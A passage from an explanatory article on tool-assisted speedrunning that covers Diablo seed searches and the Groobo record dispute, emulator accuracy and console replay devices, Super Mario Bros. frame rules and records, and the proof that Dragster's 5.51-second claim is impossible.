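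The generator in *Hagane* has two bytes of state, enough for 65,536 values, but it returns to zero after only 1,558 calls. Its numbers are also slightly uneven. One boss, Shura-Oh, exposes its weak spot on the right in 25.16 percent of cases and on the left in 24.71 percent, so a player who can't control the generator is very slightly better off standing on the right.

### Searching every dungeon in Diablo

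*Diablo*, a 1997 role-playing game for Windows, builds its 16 dungeon levels from random numbers. Cecil and Brown, in *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun*, describe how:

1. When the player starts a new game, the seed is the current date and time, in seconds since the beginning of 1970.
2. The generator $x' = (22{,}695{,}477x + 1) \bmod 2^{32}$ produces 16 numbers in a row, one for each level. The game treats each as a signed number, drops any minus sign, and stores the result in the save file.
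3. On the player's first visit to a level, the game uses that level's number as a seed for the layout, then uses it again for the monsters and items.

So the starting second determines the whole dungeon. The game accepts dates only up to the end of 2038, which leaves 2,177,452,800 possible seeds. That is about half the number of four-frame input sequences on an NES controller, so a program can go through every seed. A team from several communities, including people who had worked on the game's decompilation, wrote a program that generates the levels and measures the walk between the stairs.

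The team used this research to make a TAS. *Submission #9396* (staphen, AJenbo and colleagues) lists its time as 4:10.31. The TAS runs on an emulated Windows 95 PC under libTAS. Under Speed Demos Archive's timing method, which counts only time when the player has control, it takes 1:46. TASVideos (2024) published it on 27 December 2024.

Live players also began using a chosen dungeon. With the seed 761519344, which corresponds to an evening in February 1994, xavier_sp finished the game in 5:00.87. Cecil and Brown list the record for ordinary live runs as 12:55, by Funkmastermp. A good dungeon therefore seems to save several minutes, though the two players and their routes also differ.

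### Groobo's record

The same search produced evidence against a famous record. In 2009, Speed Demos Archive published a 3:12 run of *Diablo* by Maciej Maselewski, known as Groobo. It consisted of 27 segments, which the site allowed because players could save and retry the next part as often as they liked. The team planned to model the TAS on this run, but noticed that the stairs were suspiciously close together on the first nine levels.

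The team copied the floor tiles visible in the video into a level editor and had a program search for matching layouts. It then compared monsters and objects to find the starting time of each game. Over several weeks it checked all $2^{32}$ seeds, including those with dates the game doesn't accept. No seed produced the sequence of levels in the video.

The team identified 13 of the 16 levels individually, from games that began between 22 and 24 December 2008. Only levels 7 and 8 came from the same game. Readers can check this using the numbers Cecil and Brown give for the levels. Level 7's number is 894,816,128. From it, the generator produces 2,734,486,913, which is −1,560,480,383 as a signed number, and dropping the minus sign gives level 8's number. Level 5's number is 1,293,295,771. The next level in the same game should have 989,726,184 or 989,726,186, depending on whether the game dropped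 a minus sign, but level 6 in the video has 2,062,861,350, so levels 5 and 6 can't be from the same game.

Other details don't match any unaltered game. On level 9, a monster drops Naj's Puzzler, a staff that Groobo needs for the rest of the run. The level's layout matches a possible game, but that game has different monsters near the entrance. Only two seeds put the monsters where they stand in the video. Those seeds correspond to dates in 2056 and 2074, and neither produces the staff. The team found no exact match for levels 3 and 4.

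The team also tested the final fight with a TAS that started from the same level seed. The monsters behaved as they did in the video for 1.5 seconds, then acted differently. The team suspected that Groobo's fireballs were doing more damage than those in the TAS, which would change how the monsters reacted. It had estimated that his character was at level 12 from the amount of mana (magical energy) he used. The TAS matched the video only after the team raised the damage to roughly that of a level 26 character.

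Groobo replied in August 2024 that the run was "a segmented/spliced run" and that he had never presented it as anything else. He confirmed using a separate save file for each floor, which is consistent with the search results. The dispute is over whether the rules permitted this. The archive's rules described segments as a way to save and continue a game, which hardly covers joining floors from a dozen different games. Separate saves also don't explain the staff or the fireballs. Groobo said he had used a character editor only for research, not in any recorded segment.

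The search could show that a combination of levels never occurs if the team had reconstructed the generator correctly, and the 13 matching levels are good evidence that it had. It couldn't determine what Groobo intended. PC Gamer's *Diablo speedrun sleuths proved its 15 year world record was fake* calls the run faked, while Cecil and Brown call it illegitimate but allow that he may have had no malicious intent. Speed Demos Archive removed all of Groobo's *Diablo* runs on 10 September 2024 and offered to reverse the decision if he could provide "something concrete to help his case".

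## Emulator errors and playback on real consoles

The search through *Diablo*'s dungeons depended on the accuracy of the team's copy of the game's random number generator. Similarly, the time of a TAS made in an emulator applies to the real game only if the emulator behaves like the console. An emulator can get many details wrong and still be fine to play on. If a door opens a frame late, a person walks through it a frame late and never notices. The same error can ruin an input file, because each input is fixed to a particular frame.

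### Lag frames

A console has about a sixtieth of a second to compute each frame. When the work takes longer, the console shows the old picture again, and many games don't read the controller until the work is done. To predict these lag frames, an emulator has to reproduce the time that each instruction and memory access takes. When the work almost fills the frame, even a tiny timing error can add or remove a lag frame.

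Suppose Mario has to jump on frame 3, which lags on the real console but not in the emulator. A device that plays the input file back on the console can move through it in two ways.

| Frame | Emulator | Console, new entry on every frame | Console, new entry at every read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right + A | no read | no read |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right + A |
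| 5 | Left | Left | Right |
| 6 | | | Left |

If the device moves to the next input every frame, the game never receives the jump, and Mario runs into the enemy he should have cleared. If the device waits until the game reads the controller, Mario jumps one frame late, but the enemy usually stands still during the lag too, so the jump still works.

Waiting doesn't help with anything that keeps counting during lag. Suppose the toy generator from the previous section steps once per frame, and an enemy draws 14 in the emulator and drops a key. On the console, the enemy draws one frame later, gets 9 and drops nothing, so the run desyncs. *Super Mario Land* on the Game Boy has this kind of problem. According to TASVideos, its bonus rooms depend on the frame on which Mario finishes a world, so a player who adapted an old run for the console sometimes had to waste frames to get the fire flower.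 *Trip World* was easier to adapt because it needed only one or two extra frames at each screen transition.

Such errors can add up to a lot of time. TASVideos puts a 2016 run of the Game Boy game *Bubble Ghost* about 25.3 seconds ahead of the previous run after allowing for the more accurate emulator, although the newer run looks slower.

In *Console Verification R & D*, Alyosha judged that replay devices were mostly far ahead of emulators, and cited *GoldenEye* for the Nintendo 64 as a game that no emulator reproduced closely enough. Bigbass, who builds replay devices, explained in the same thread that if a frame takes 17 milliseconds instead of the 16.7 available, the Nintendo 64 repeats the previous picture, but many games read the controller again anyway. The late frame still uses the buttons read when it started, so the game ignores the extra reading. An emulator that puts the lag in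 the wrong place therefore discards the wrong input. *Super Mario 64* and *Mario Kart 64* don't make the extra reading, which is why their runs play back reliably on the console.

### Memory at power-on

A TAS also needs the same starting state every time. A real console's memory can contain almost anything at power-on, whereas an emulator usually fills it with a fixed pattern. The difference matters only if the game uses memory it hasn't cleared. Some NES games take their random numbers from such memory, so the same inputs can give different results after each power-on.

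Since version 2.3.0, the emulator FCEUX has had an option to fill the memory with random values, so an author can check in advance whether a run depends on the memory's initial contents. When Bigbass tried this with *Mickey Mousecapade*, the enemies appeared in different places each time. ViGreyTech, another community member, wrote a program that puts chosen values into the NES's memory and then loops while the user swaps the cartridge for the real game. The game then starts from a known state.

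### How a replay device works

The direct test of an emulator is to play the file on the console, which TAS makers call console verification. On an NES it works like this:

1. A script plays the file in the emulator and writes out the inputs that the game reads. TASVideos explains that emulators store an input for every frame, including frames on which the game reads none, so the script has to remove the extra ones.
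2. The operator plugs the replay device into the controller port and starts the console.
3. The game sends a signal called a latch, at which a real controller would record which buttons the player is holding. The device prepares the next entry from the file.
4. The game sends a series of clock pulses, and the device returns one button at a time in the order A, B, Select, Start, Up, Down, Left, Right. For B and Right together, it returns 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.
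5. At the next latch, the device moves to the next entry.
6. The operator films the screen and compares the result with the emulator's. TASBot's *Replay devices* counts a run as verified if it finishes without a desync.

In some NES games, certain sound effects make the game read the controller several times in one frame, so a simple playback device would use up several entries of recorded input. The usual fix is to repeat the same entry for every read within about 8 milliseconds, or half a frame. The console can also send stray clock pulses, so the device ignores any pulse that comes within a few millionths of a second of the last one.

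According to Linux Journal, the idea of playing runs back on real consoles dates from 2006, but work on the first devices began only in 2009. A TASVideos member called true started one for the NES, and a hacker called Jaku, unknown to the TAS community, built another that completed the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* In 2011 micro500 played back a whole run of the game, which Linux Journal credits to improvements in the emulator FCEUX. By the end of that year, SoulCal's Droid64 had played back a run that collected all 120 stars in *Super Mario 64* on a real console.

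Allan Cecil, known as dwangoAC, wanted to show such runs at the 2014 charity marathon and tried to control an NES from a Raspberry Pi, a small Linux computer. Linux checked the wires too slowly and missed clock pulses, which can be less than a microsecond apart. Cecil therefore added a board made by a user called true, which stored upcoming inputs and responded to the console directly. He mounted the board and the Raspberry Pi on a toy robot, and the community named the result TASBot. The team later used TASLink, a four-port device by micro500, to finish four *Super Mario* games at once with a single sequence of button presses.

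micro500 has since archived TASLink. TASBot lists TAStm32 as the device that volunteers maintain, and VeriTAS as a newer one that Bigbass is developing. Each device used to have its own file format, which often left out settings needed for playback. In 2025 ViGreyTech and Bigbass published a common format that stores all of this in one file, according to TASVideos.

### What a playback proves

A complete playback is strong evidence that the tricks in a run work on the real machine, because a long run is very unlikely to reach the ending by luck after a desync. One success therefore counts even if several attempts failed first. But the playback doesn't show that the run is as fast as possible, and it tests the emulator only in the situations that occur in the run.

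Agreement between two emulators is weaker evidence, since both can have the same error. An earlier run of *Mike Tyson's Punch-Out!!* worked in the emulators NESHawk and Mesen but desynced on an NES. Bigbass later got the newer run to work. Verified runs are also useful for testing emulators. TiKevin83 combined 41 of them into an automatic test for Gambatte Speedrun, a Game Boy emulator, so its programmers can see which runs no longer work.

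People also disagree about how much they may change a file and still call it verified. A TASVideos discussion gives three possible standards. The strictest requires the console to accept the original inputs and finish on the same frame as the emulator. A looser one allows a different finishing time, and the loosest also allows the operator to add or remove lag frames and empty inputs. Meeting even the loosest standard is good evidence that the glitches are real, but only the strictest confirms the time.

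A playback can fail because of the emulator, the device or the console, and the pattern of failures can help identify which. Bigbass's attempts at *Bionic Commando* always failed at the same menu, almost nine minutes in, so the cause was probably something repeatable, such as an emulation error or a flaw in the device. A run of *Streemerz* desynced on the NES exactly as it did in FCEUX when FCEUX used a different simulation of the picture chip, which suggested that the emulator was at fault. Alyosha then adapted the *Streemerz* runs to a newer emulator, but they failed at varying points on the console. Bigbass suspected data left over in memory, although Alyosha had checked and believed that the game didn't use any.

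The controller connection can cause failures too. *Trimming the Herbs* is a level of about 15 seconds in *Super Mario Maker* on the Wii U, and its creator had used recorded inputs to beat it. The engineer behind the blog Downtown Doug Brown sent the same inputs through a modified wireless controller and needed roughly 50 to 100 attempts before they worked. In a test that should have produced a press every 100 milliseconds, the console measured gaps of 66 to 133 milliseconds, so presses could arrive up to two frames early or late. Moving the controller further away made the timing errors worse.

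He then replaced the wireless link with a USB connection, and the inputs worked at least 90 percent of the time. When he also timed the inputs by the console's video signal, they worked 39 times in a row, and he reports no failure in hundreds of plays. The game apparently behaved consistently enough for a level of this length, and most of the variation came from the wireless controller.

### The rising platforms on the Wii

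Nintendo re-released *Super Mario 64* for the Wii, which runs the game in an emulator. Kotaku Australia reports that a player called Andru left this version idle and later found that some platforms in the level Bowser in the Fire Sea had risen from their normal position in the lava.

The platforms bob up and down, and the game has to round each new height because it calculates more digits than it can store. The Nintendo 64 rounds to the nearest number it can store, while the Wii's emulator cuts off the extra digits, which always moves the result toward zero. Suppose a machine can store only one decimal place, and a platform at −10 moves up by 0.26 and then down by 0.26. With rounding to the nearest number, the platform goes to −9.7 and then back to −10. With the extra digits cut off, it goes to −9.7 and then to −9.9, so it ends 0.1 higher than it started.

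| Move | Rounding to the nearest value | Rounding toward zero |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Up 0.26 | −9.7 | −9.7 |
| Down 0.26 | −10.0 | −9.9 |
| Up 0.26 | −9.7 | −9.6 |
| Down 0.26 | −10.0 | −9.8 |

On the second line, rounding to the nearest value and cutting off the last digit both turn −9.74 into −9.7. The next result, −9.96, rounds to −10.0, but cutting off the last digit leaves −9.9. With that method, the platform therefore rises by 0.1 each cycle and never drops back. A platform above zero would sink in the same way.

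The game's real errors are much smaller. It stores heights as floating-point numbers with 24 binary digits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 units from zero, neighboring values are 1/4,096 of a unit apart. If cutting off digits loses half that gap on average, a platform 3,000 units below zero would rise by 1/8,192 of a unit per update, or about 1,000 units in 78 hours at 30 updates a second. This is only an estimate, but it shows how an error far too small to see can change the route through a level.

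Marbler used the drift to finish the game with 70 stars without ever pressing A, the jump button, which Gizmodo Australia reports nobody had done before. In Bowser in the Fire Sea, a player normally climbs a pole and has to press A to get off it. Marbler waited for the platforms to drift high enough to bypass the pole. He left the console running for 6 hours, touched the lava to gain a lot of upward speed, and stored that speed while he punched his way to the edge of a platform. After another 72 hours, he could clip through a wall to the next part of the level. Without the stored speed, the wait would have been about eight days.

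The whole run took 86 hours and 48.5 minutes, of which he played for about nine hours. Near the end, he needed an enemy called a Chuckya to throw Mario in the right direction. The chance of this was normally 1 in 32, but he raised it to 18 in 32 by manipulating the enemy's movements. On the Nintendo 64, players still needed one full press of A.

A live player had thus finished such a run before anyone made a TAS of it. Marbler explained that the *Super Mario 64* community requires a TAS to play back on a console, and that the Wii version has too many problems to allow this unless the TAS is very short. The drift is regular because the Wii makes the same rounding error every time, so a machine can be deterministic and still differ from the console it imitates.

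### Reading the controller 104 times in one frame

Some exploits work on a real console but are impossible in an emulator that simplifies the console too much. The NES has a fault that can garble a controller reading if the console fetches a piece of recorded sound at the same moment. Programmers knew about this, so *Super Mario Bros. 3* reads the controller repeatedly until two readings in a row match. It normally needs two readings, or up to four if the fault occurs. As the TAS author -7 explains, *Super Mario Bros.* doesn't use recorded sound of this kind, so it has no such loop.

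A player can keep the loop going by changing the buttons before every reading, so that each reading differs from the last. Each extra reading takes 222 processor cycles, or 124 millionths of a second, according to TASVideos. The buttons therefore have to change 8,000 times a second, which a replay device can do but a person can't. If the player alternates between A and no buttons, the game stays in the loop for most of the frame and is still there when it has to begin another task. This starts a chain of errors that leads to the ending.

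Masterjun and ais523 first used the trick in a valid run, which took 0.78 seconds; the previous record in the category was 2:54.98. OnehundredthCoin reduced the time to 0.32 seconds and then to 0.22, or 13 frames, according to TASVideos. The game spends the first ten frames setting up the title screen. The eleventh contains 104 controller readings, which take 124 microseconds each and fill more than three quarters of the frame.

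An ordinary input file can't describe this run because it holds only one set of button presses per frame. Alyosha had to write SubNESHawk, a version of the emulator that accepts new input each time the controller is read. The replay device must also change its output at each reading, so a filter that repeats the same entry for half a frame would spoil the run. With 104 readings, $256^{104}$ input sequences (about $10^{250}$) are possible within one frame, so calculations that assume 256 possible inputs per frame underestimate what the player can do on such a console.

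Bigbass verified the 13-frame run, according to TASVideos. The judge of the 0.78-second run had noted that playback on an NES didn't work on every attempt, but concluded that the successful playback ruled out an emulator bug. The result is repeatable only if the readings and the other events in the frame happen in the right order, and a file with one row per frame doesn't record that order.

### The upward warp in Super Mario 64

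Playback on a console can't explain the unreproduced upward warp in *Super Mario 64*, because nobody has a file of the inputs that preceded it. Buchanan had matched the movement by changing one bit of Mario's height. The game stores this height as a floating-point number, with an exponent that sets its size, so changing a single bit can make a large difference. For example, clearing one bit of the exponent could divide a height of −2,400 by four, putting Mario at −600, which is 1,800 units higher.

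In a discussion on TASVideos, the player Ramzi argued that ordinary inputs might still have caused it, through a bug that gave Mario an enormous upward speed for a single frame and that people reading the code had missed. Another player, nim, replied that the community had the complete source code and had spent many hundreds of hours looking for such a bug. Xander, who makes TASes of the game, also thought that no inputs could flip the bit, and said he would be very impressed if someone tried every nine-second input sequence and proved him wrong.

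That search makes a bug unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Attempts to recreate the inputs are even less conclusive. One player said that people had tried the streamer's entire sequence without success, but Ramzi could find only one attempt, which had matched about 30 of 300 frames.

nim wrote that nobody who knew the game well believed the popular theory of a cosmic ray (a particle from space), and also rejected the idea of a tilted cartridge, which produces different and easily recognized errors. nim thought a defect in the console or an electrical disturbance more plausible. Another speedrunner's Nintendo 64 was prone to similar warps, and nim remembered hearing a noise in the streamer's house at the moment of the glitch. Against a permanent defect, someone had bought the streamer's console and found nothing wrong with its processor. A brief disturbance would leave no trace, which makes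 it hard to rule out but also hard to confirm.

If a hardware fault did cause the warp, no list of inputs can reproduce it, because the inputs didn't determine what happened. TAS makers can reasonably ignore such rare events when they plan a run, but they can't assume that every strange event in a recording of a real console comes from the game's code.

### The Super Nintendo's two clocks

On the Super Nintendo, small differences between consoles cause trouble much more often. The main processor takes its timing from a stable quartz crystal, but the separate audio unit uses a cheaper ceramic resonator, whose frequency changes with temperature. Nintendo's documentation specifies an audio rate of 32,000 samples a second. Emulator developers noticed as early as 2007 that some consoles ran faster, and emulators now generally use 32,040, as 404 Media's *Super Nintendo Hardware Is Running Faster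 as It Ages* explains.

In February 2025, Cecil asked owners to measure their consoles' sample rates. Time Extension's *SNES Consoles Appear To Be "Getting Faster" As They Age* (2025) reports that the 143 responses averaged 32,076 samples a second, and that the rate rose by 8 as the consoles warmed up. Cecil also left a console in a freezer overnight, and its rate differed by 32. The spread between consoles was much larger, at 217, according to IFLScience's *Ancient Nintendo SNES Console Appears To Be Running Faster As It Ages*.

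Cecil found that measurements from later years tended to be higher, which suggests that the resonators speed up with age. But a survey of different consoles can't show that any single console has sped up. Hackaday's *The SNES Seems To Be Getting Faster Over Time* (2025) notes that the hardware may always have been a little faster than the documentation says. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to measure the same consoles repeatedly over several years at the same temperature.

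The difference hardly matters for live players. The fastest console that 404 Media mentions ran at 32,182, about 0.6 percent above the specification, and Cecil expects even such a console to gain less than a second over a full speedrun. A TAS is more sensitive because the main processor sometimes has to wait for the audio unit. Suppose the game waits 10 milliseconds for it at the specified rate and has another 6.68 milliseconds of work to do. The total of 16.68 milliseconds exceeds the 16.64 milliseconds in a frame, so the game lags. On the fastest console, the wait takes 9.94 milliseconds, so the total is 16.62 and the game doesn't lag.

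The same file can therefore desync on one Super Nintendo and work on another, or fail on a cold console and work on a warm one. An emulator with a fixed audio rate always gives the same result, but it represents only one of the many consoles people own. A real console's behavior depends on the relative speed of its two clocks as well as on the inputs and starting memory. In Alyosha's thread, Amaraticando suggests making a run less sensitive to clock differences by triggering different sounds earlier or giving up a frame, so that the game either always lags or never lags at the point where lag was uncertain.

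## How close the records come to the minimum time

Playing an input file back on a console can confirm its time, but leaves open whether the game could end sooner. Let $T^*$ be the smallest number of frames in which any input sequence finishes the game. A working file of $T$ frames proves that

$$T^* \le T,$$

so $T$ is an upper bound on the minimum. A lower bound is a number $L$ that $T^*$ can't be below. To prove one, somebody has to rule out every faster input sequence, including all those that nobody has tried. The record is perfect if the two bounds meet.

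Crude lower bounds are often easy to find. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario runs at no more than 2.5 pixels a frame, so running across a hypothetical 3,000-pixel stretch takes him at least 1,200 frames. But he can also advance without running. As MrWint explains on TASVideos, a block that pushes Mario out of a wall changes his position directly, and a wrong warp can skip the stretch altogether. A lower bound has to allow for every glitch in the game, even those that players haven't discovered.

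### How the frame rule rounds up each level

The frame rule in *Super Mario Bros.* comes from the way the game measures long delays. A one-byte timer that counts down once per frame can last only 255 frames, or 4.2 seconds. The programmers therefore added timers that count down once every 21 frames and can last 89 seconds. One of these controls the pause after a level, so the next level can begin only on a frame when these timers count down. At 60.0988 frames a second, those frames are 0.349 seconds apart.

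Suppose the ticks fall on multiples of 21 and the best known inputs finish a level on frame 1,500. The next level begins on frame 1,512. If Mario finishes eight frames sooner, he waits longer and the next level still begins on frame 1,512. To start it on the previous tick, he has to finish by frame 1,491.

This makes a proof easier, because nobody has to find the exact minimum for the level. It is enough to show that no inputs finish by frame 1,491. More generally, if the fastest known inputs take $U$ frames and $L$ is a proven lower bound, the level is settled when

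$$\lceil L/21 \rceil = \lceil U/21 \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The earlier levels could therefore be settled one at a time.

For some levels, a proof would need an almost exact lower bound. According to MrWint, the best inputs for level 1-1 miss a faster tick by exactly one frame. In 4-2, the fastest method known to HappyLee (2010), in *Submission #2964*, missed one by two frames. A full proof would also have to consider whether losing 21 frames early could change the enemies' behavior enough to save 42 later.

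Lag frames are an exception, since the timers stop during lag and each lag frame delays everything after it by one frame. MrWint's run without warps beat the previous record by 45 frames: 21 in World 1, 21 in level 4-4, and 3 in 6-4, where the old run had lagged. Many smaller improvements in the same run did not reduce its total time.

There is no wait for another level after 8-4, the last level. The run ends when Mario touches the axe behind Bowser, so each frame saved in 8-4 shortens the run. Proving the level optimal would require finding its exact minimum time.

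### Two clocks

TASVideos times a run from power-on to the last input. Live runners time theirs from when the player gains control of Mario to when he touches the axe. HappyLee's run of 17,868 frames therefore takes 4:57.31 on TASVideos but 4:54.032 by the live leaderboards' method, a difference of 197 frames.

A TAS can tie a record under one timing method and be slower under another. *Submission #7463* (Thegame22, 2022) matched the record of 4:54.032 by the live method, but its TASVideos time was 4:58.72 because the player waited before starting the game. The last input can also come before the end of the run. In *Submission #740* (pom, 2005), the player releases the last button 22 frames before Mario touches the axe.

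All the times below use the live method.

### The records in Super Mario Bros.

The fastest route uses warp zones to skip all but 8 of the 32 levels: 1-1, 1-2, 4-1, 4-2, 8-1, 8-2, 8-3 and 8-4. Some press reports overlook the skipped levels. Digitec's *World record in ‘Super Mario Bros.’* credits the Brazilian player LeKukie with perfect play through the first 31 levels, but he played only seven before 8-4.

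HappyLee's 4:54.032 is the fastest TAS, and it depends on pressing left and right at the same time. An unmodified NES controller doesn't allow this, and live leaderboards ban it. In April 2019, Maru370 made a TAS without it in 4:54.265, one frame faster than the previous best under those rules. zdoroviy_antony (2019) matched that time with a different input file in *Submission #6456*, and explained that pressing both directions lets Mario speed up and slow down faster. The frame rule cancels this advantage in the levels before 8-4, so the whole 14-frame difference comes from that last level.

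Live players have come very close to Maru370's time. The table lists a selection of their records.

| Date | Player | Time | Frames behind 4:54.265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2021 | Niftski | 4:54.948 | 41 |
| 7 August 2022 | Niftski | 4:54.798 | 32 |
| 6 September 2023 | Niftski | 4:54.631 | 22 |
| 9 January 2025 | Niftski | 4:54.565 | 18 |
| 18 December 2025 | averge11 | 4:54.415 | 9 |
| 2 June 2026 | LeKukie | 4:54.365 | 6 |
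| 13 August 2026 | Niftski | 4:54.332 | 4 |
| 31 October 2026 | Niftski | 4:54.299 | 2 |

The 2023 record was the first to match the TAS up to 8-4. Niftski used a faster setup for the wrong warp in 4-2, which saved one 21-frame step. HappyLee had proposed the idea in 2018, but players thought it too hard to perform live until KingOfJonnyBoy found another method. The new record was 10 frames faster than the old one, so Niftski must have lost about 11 frames elsewhere, presumably in 8-4.

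Since then, players have been able to gain time only in 8-4. In August 2026, GamesRadar+ reported that runners had performed each part of the game perfectly, though not all in one run. According to まみむめRTA in *人類限界へあと0.03秒！* (2026), Niftski succeeded at all five fast accelerations in 8-4 during the October record run. That was still the record in early November.

### Is 4:54.265 the minimum?

Tool-assisted runs show that 4:54.265 is possible, but they don't show that a faster time is impossible. Reports about these records often call it the perfect time, and GamesRadar+ writes that tool-assisted runs show what a perfect run would be. By that reasoning, the perfect time would have been 4:54.282 before Maru370 saved a frame in 2019. Kotaku Australia was more careful when it reported Maru370's run, writing that "one could consider it a theoretical best time" for live runs.

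HappyLee's record replaced a run by klmz that HappyLee described in the submission as one of the most unbeatable on the site. HappyLee beat it by one frame after thinking of a better way to slow down in the underwater part of 8-4. Other players have since tied HappyLee's time, but nobody has beaten it.

The best evidence that little time remains to be saved comes from MrWint, who searched short sections of the game exhaustively with the simplified model of Mario's movement. Most of the results were the same as the existing inputs or only slightly faster. MrWint found nowhere to save even a frame in the run with warps, even though HappyLee had apparently chosen the inputs by hand.

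The model's minimum isn't a lower bound for the real game, however. MrWint's program couldn't solve a whole level, because even at about 10 bytes per state, a home computer could hold only around a billion states. The model also left out enemies. Mario can bounce off an enemy to reach places he can't reach by jumping, so the real game may allow a faster time than the model does. If enemies were only obstacles, removing them could never make the best time slower, and the model's minimum would be a lower bound. MrWint wrote that a new strategy could still beat the run, though better optimization of the known one could not.

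### Dragster and the 5.51-second claim

The 1980 Atari game *Dragster* is simple enough for a complete search. The player drives a car down a short, straight track, using only the gas and the clutch. In 1982 Todd Rogers claimed a time of 5.51 seconds, which stood as a record for 35 years. The manual challenged players to match 5.74 seconds, and an Activision employee had managed 5.64 before the game came out.

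The TAS author Omnigamer became suspicious because nobody except Rogers had done better than 5.61. He disassembled the game and, as he describes on TASVideos, built a spreadsheet that simulates it. The game updates each car every other frame, about 30 times a second, so the only possible times near the record are 5.51, 5.54, 5.57 and 5.61.

*Dragster Physics* sets out the rules as a short program. Let $g$ be the gear, from 1 to 4, and $r$ the tachometer reading, which can't exceed 31 without destroying the engine. The car has a target speed of

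$$2^{g-1}r,$$

plus a bonus of 1, 2 or 4 in the second, third and fourth gears if $r$ is at least 20. On each update, the car gains 2 units of speed if it is below the target and loses 1 if it is above. Its speed doesn't change while the player holds the clutch. Shifting up too early also has a cost, because the tachometer drops by 1 whenever the target is at least 16 above the car's speed.

The car has to travel 24,832 units, and its top speed is 253 units per update. If it could accelerate by 2 on every update until it reached that speed, it would cover 16,002 units in the first 126 updates. It would need another 35 to finish, for a total of 161 updates, or about 5.4 seconds. This is a valid lower bound, but it ignores the time the car loses changing gears, so it doesn't rule out 5.51 seconds.

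Omnigamer's spreadsheet includes those losses. He used it to find inputs that finish in 5.57, confirmed them in an emulator, and concluded that 5.51 was impossible. But he had tried only the obvious alternatives, and noted that a program could still search for the true optimum.

*Solving Dragster Optimally* does this with dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by building on the best solutions to smaller ones. What the car can do next depends only on the clutch, gear, tachometer and speed, together with the game's frame counter. How far it has already traveled makes no difference. If two input sequences lead to the same values after the same number of updates, the program can therefore drop the one that has covered less distance. Let $D_t(x)$ be the greatest distance the car can have covered when it reaches state $x$ after $t$ updates. Then

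$$D_{t+1}(x') = \max \big( D_t(x) + v(x) \big),$$

where $v(x)$ is the car's speed in state $x$, and the maximum covers every state from which some input leads to $x'$.

There are roughly 80,000 combinations of clutch, gear, tachometer and speed, and four possible inputs at each update. A time of 5.57 takes about 167 updates, so the program needs some 54 million steps for each starting value of the frame counter, whereas there are about $10^{100}$ possible input sequences. All the states fit in memory, so unlike Jaffar, this program never has to discard a state because of a low score.

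The frame counter runs before the race and determines when the gas affects the tachometer in the higher gears. There are eight cases, and the page *Dragster* lists the greatest distance the car can cover in 5.57 seconds in each.

| Counter offset at the start | Greatest distance in 5.57 seconds | Distance past the finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24,913 | 81 |
| 2 | 24,846 | 14 |
| 4 | 24,861 | 29 |
| 6 | 24,878 | 46 |
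| 8 | 24,799 | does not finish |
| 10 | 24,808 | does not finish |
| 12 | 24,923 | 91 |
| 14 | 24,930 | 98 |

A car that finished in 5.54 seconds would move once more by 5.57. At top speed, that would put it 253 units past the line, but no car can be more than 98 units past it by then. A slower car could stay within that limit only if its speed at the finish were 98 or lower. Since speed falls by at most 1 per update, such a car couldn't have covered the track in time. The minimum is therefore 5.57, and Rogers's claim was two steps of the game's clock below it.

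This proof depends on having the right rules and starting values. According to a later submission on TASVideos, another TAS author disassembled the game independently because Omnigamer's spreadsheet might not have modeled it correctly. The spreadsheet's rules were right, but it allowed the tachometer to start only at multiples of three. A new race doesn't reset the tachometer, so it can start at any value from 0 to 31. The author searched all the starting values, and none allowed a time below 5.57. For the best tachometer values, the distances past the finish match those in the table exactly, which is unlikely to happen by accident with two separately written programs.

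Inaccurate emulation can't change this result much, because the game's timer counts passes through its main loop, however long each pass takes. The proof doesn't establish what happened in 1982. Omnigamer wrote that he couldn't tell whether Rogers had cheated, the hardware had malfunctioned, or the run had never taken place.

Twin Galaxies, which keeps video game records, removed all of Rogers's scores in 2018 and banned him from its leaderboards. In a statement quoted by NHRA, the American drag-racing association, Twin Galaxies said that times below 5.57 seconds are "not possible under standard and normal play conditions". Guinness World Records then removed his record, according to Kotaku's *Guinness officially nixes Todd Rogers Dragster records*.

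### Estimating the limit from past records

Most games are too complicated for this kind of proof, but the minimum might be estimated from how records improve. Jaime Sevilla's *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* (2021) provides data for this from 1,462 runs in 22 categories across 15 games. In most categories, the improvements got smaller over time.

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, found that the improvements follow a power law. They compared the size of each improvement with the number of earlier records in 25 categories, using data from speedrun.com. In a simple version of such a law, the $n$th improvement lowers the record by a fraction

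$$\delta_n \approx C n^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants for the category. Their statistical model uses random effects, which means that each category has its own values but the model assumes that these come from a common distribution. A category with few records can therefore borrow information from the others.

The researchers tested the model on records they hadn't used to fit it. They usually compared it with a prediction of no improvement over a fixed period, such as a month. The model had a smaller average error, and the difference was highly significant ($p < 10^{-5}$). This is good evidence that past records help predict the next ones. But a prediction of no improvement is easy to beat over many categories, and a model that forecasts next month's record well may still estimate the fastest possible time poorly.

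As an example with invented constants, suppose $C$ is 5 percent and $\alpha$ is 1.5. The first improvement lowers the record by 5 percent, the tenth by 0.16 percent and the hundredth by 0.005 percent. For a record near five minutes, the hundredth improvement saves about 0.015 seconds, slightly less than a frame. The record could still fall by about 1 percent, or 3 seconds, which is the sum of all the later improvements in the formula. If $\alpha$ were 1 or less, the later improvements would add up without limit, and the record would eventually approach zero.

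The formula also allows improvements smaller than a frame, but *Super Mario Bros.* doesn't. Only one possible time, 4:54.282, lies between Niftski's record and the TAS, and beating the TAS under the live rules would require inputs that nobody has found yet. Players know about this stopping point only because Maru370 made the TAS, since they couldn't have worked it out from the earlier live times.

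A reader who commented on *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* raised the related objection that live records depend on both discovering techniques and performing them, and that only tool-assisted runs separate the two. The *Super Mario Bros.* records support this. Between April 2021 and October 2026, live players improved the record by 39 frames while the TAS they were trying to match stayed the same. They were getting better at playing a route that a TAS had already shown to be possible, so their progress is almost no evidence of whether a faster route exists.

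### When a glitch breaks the trend

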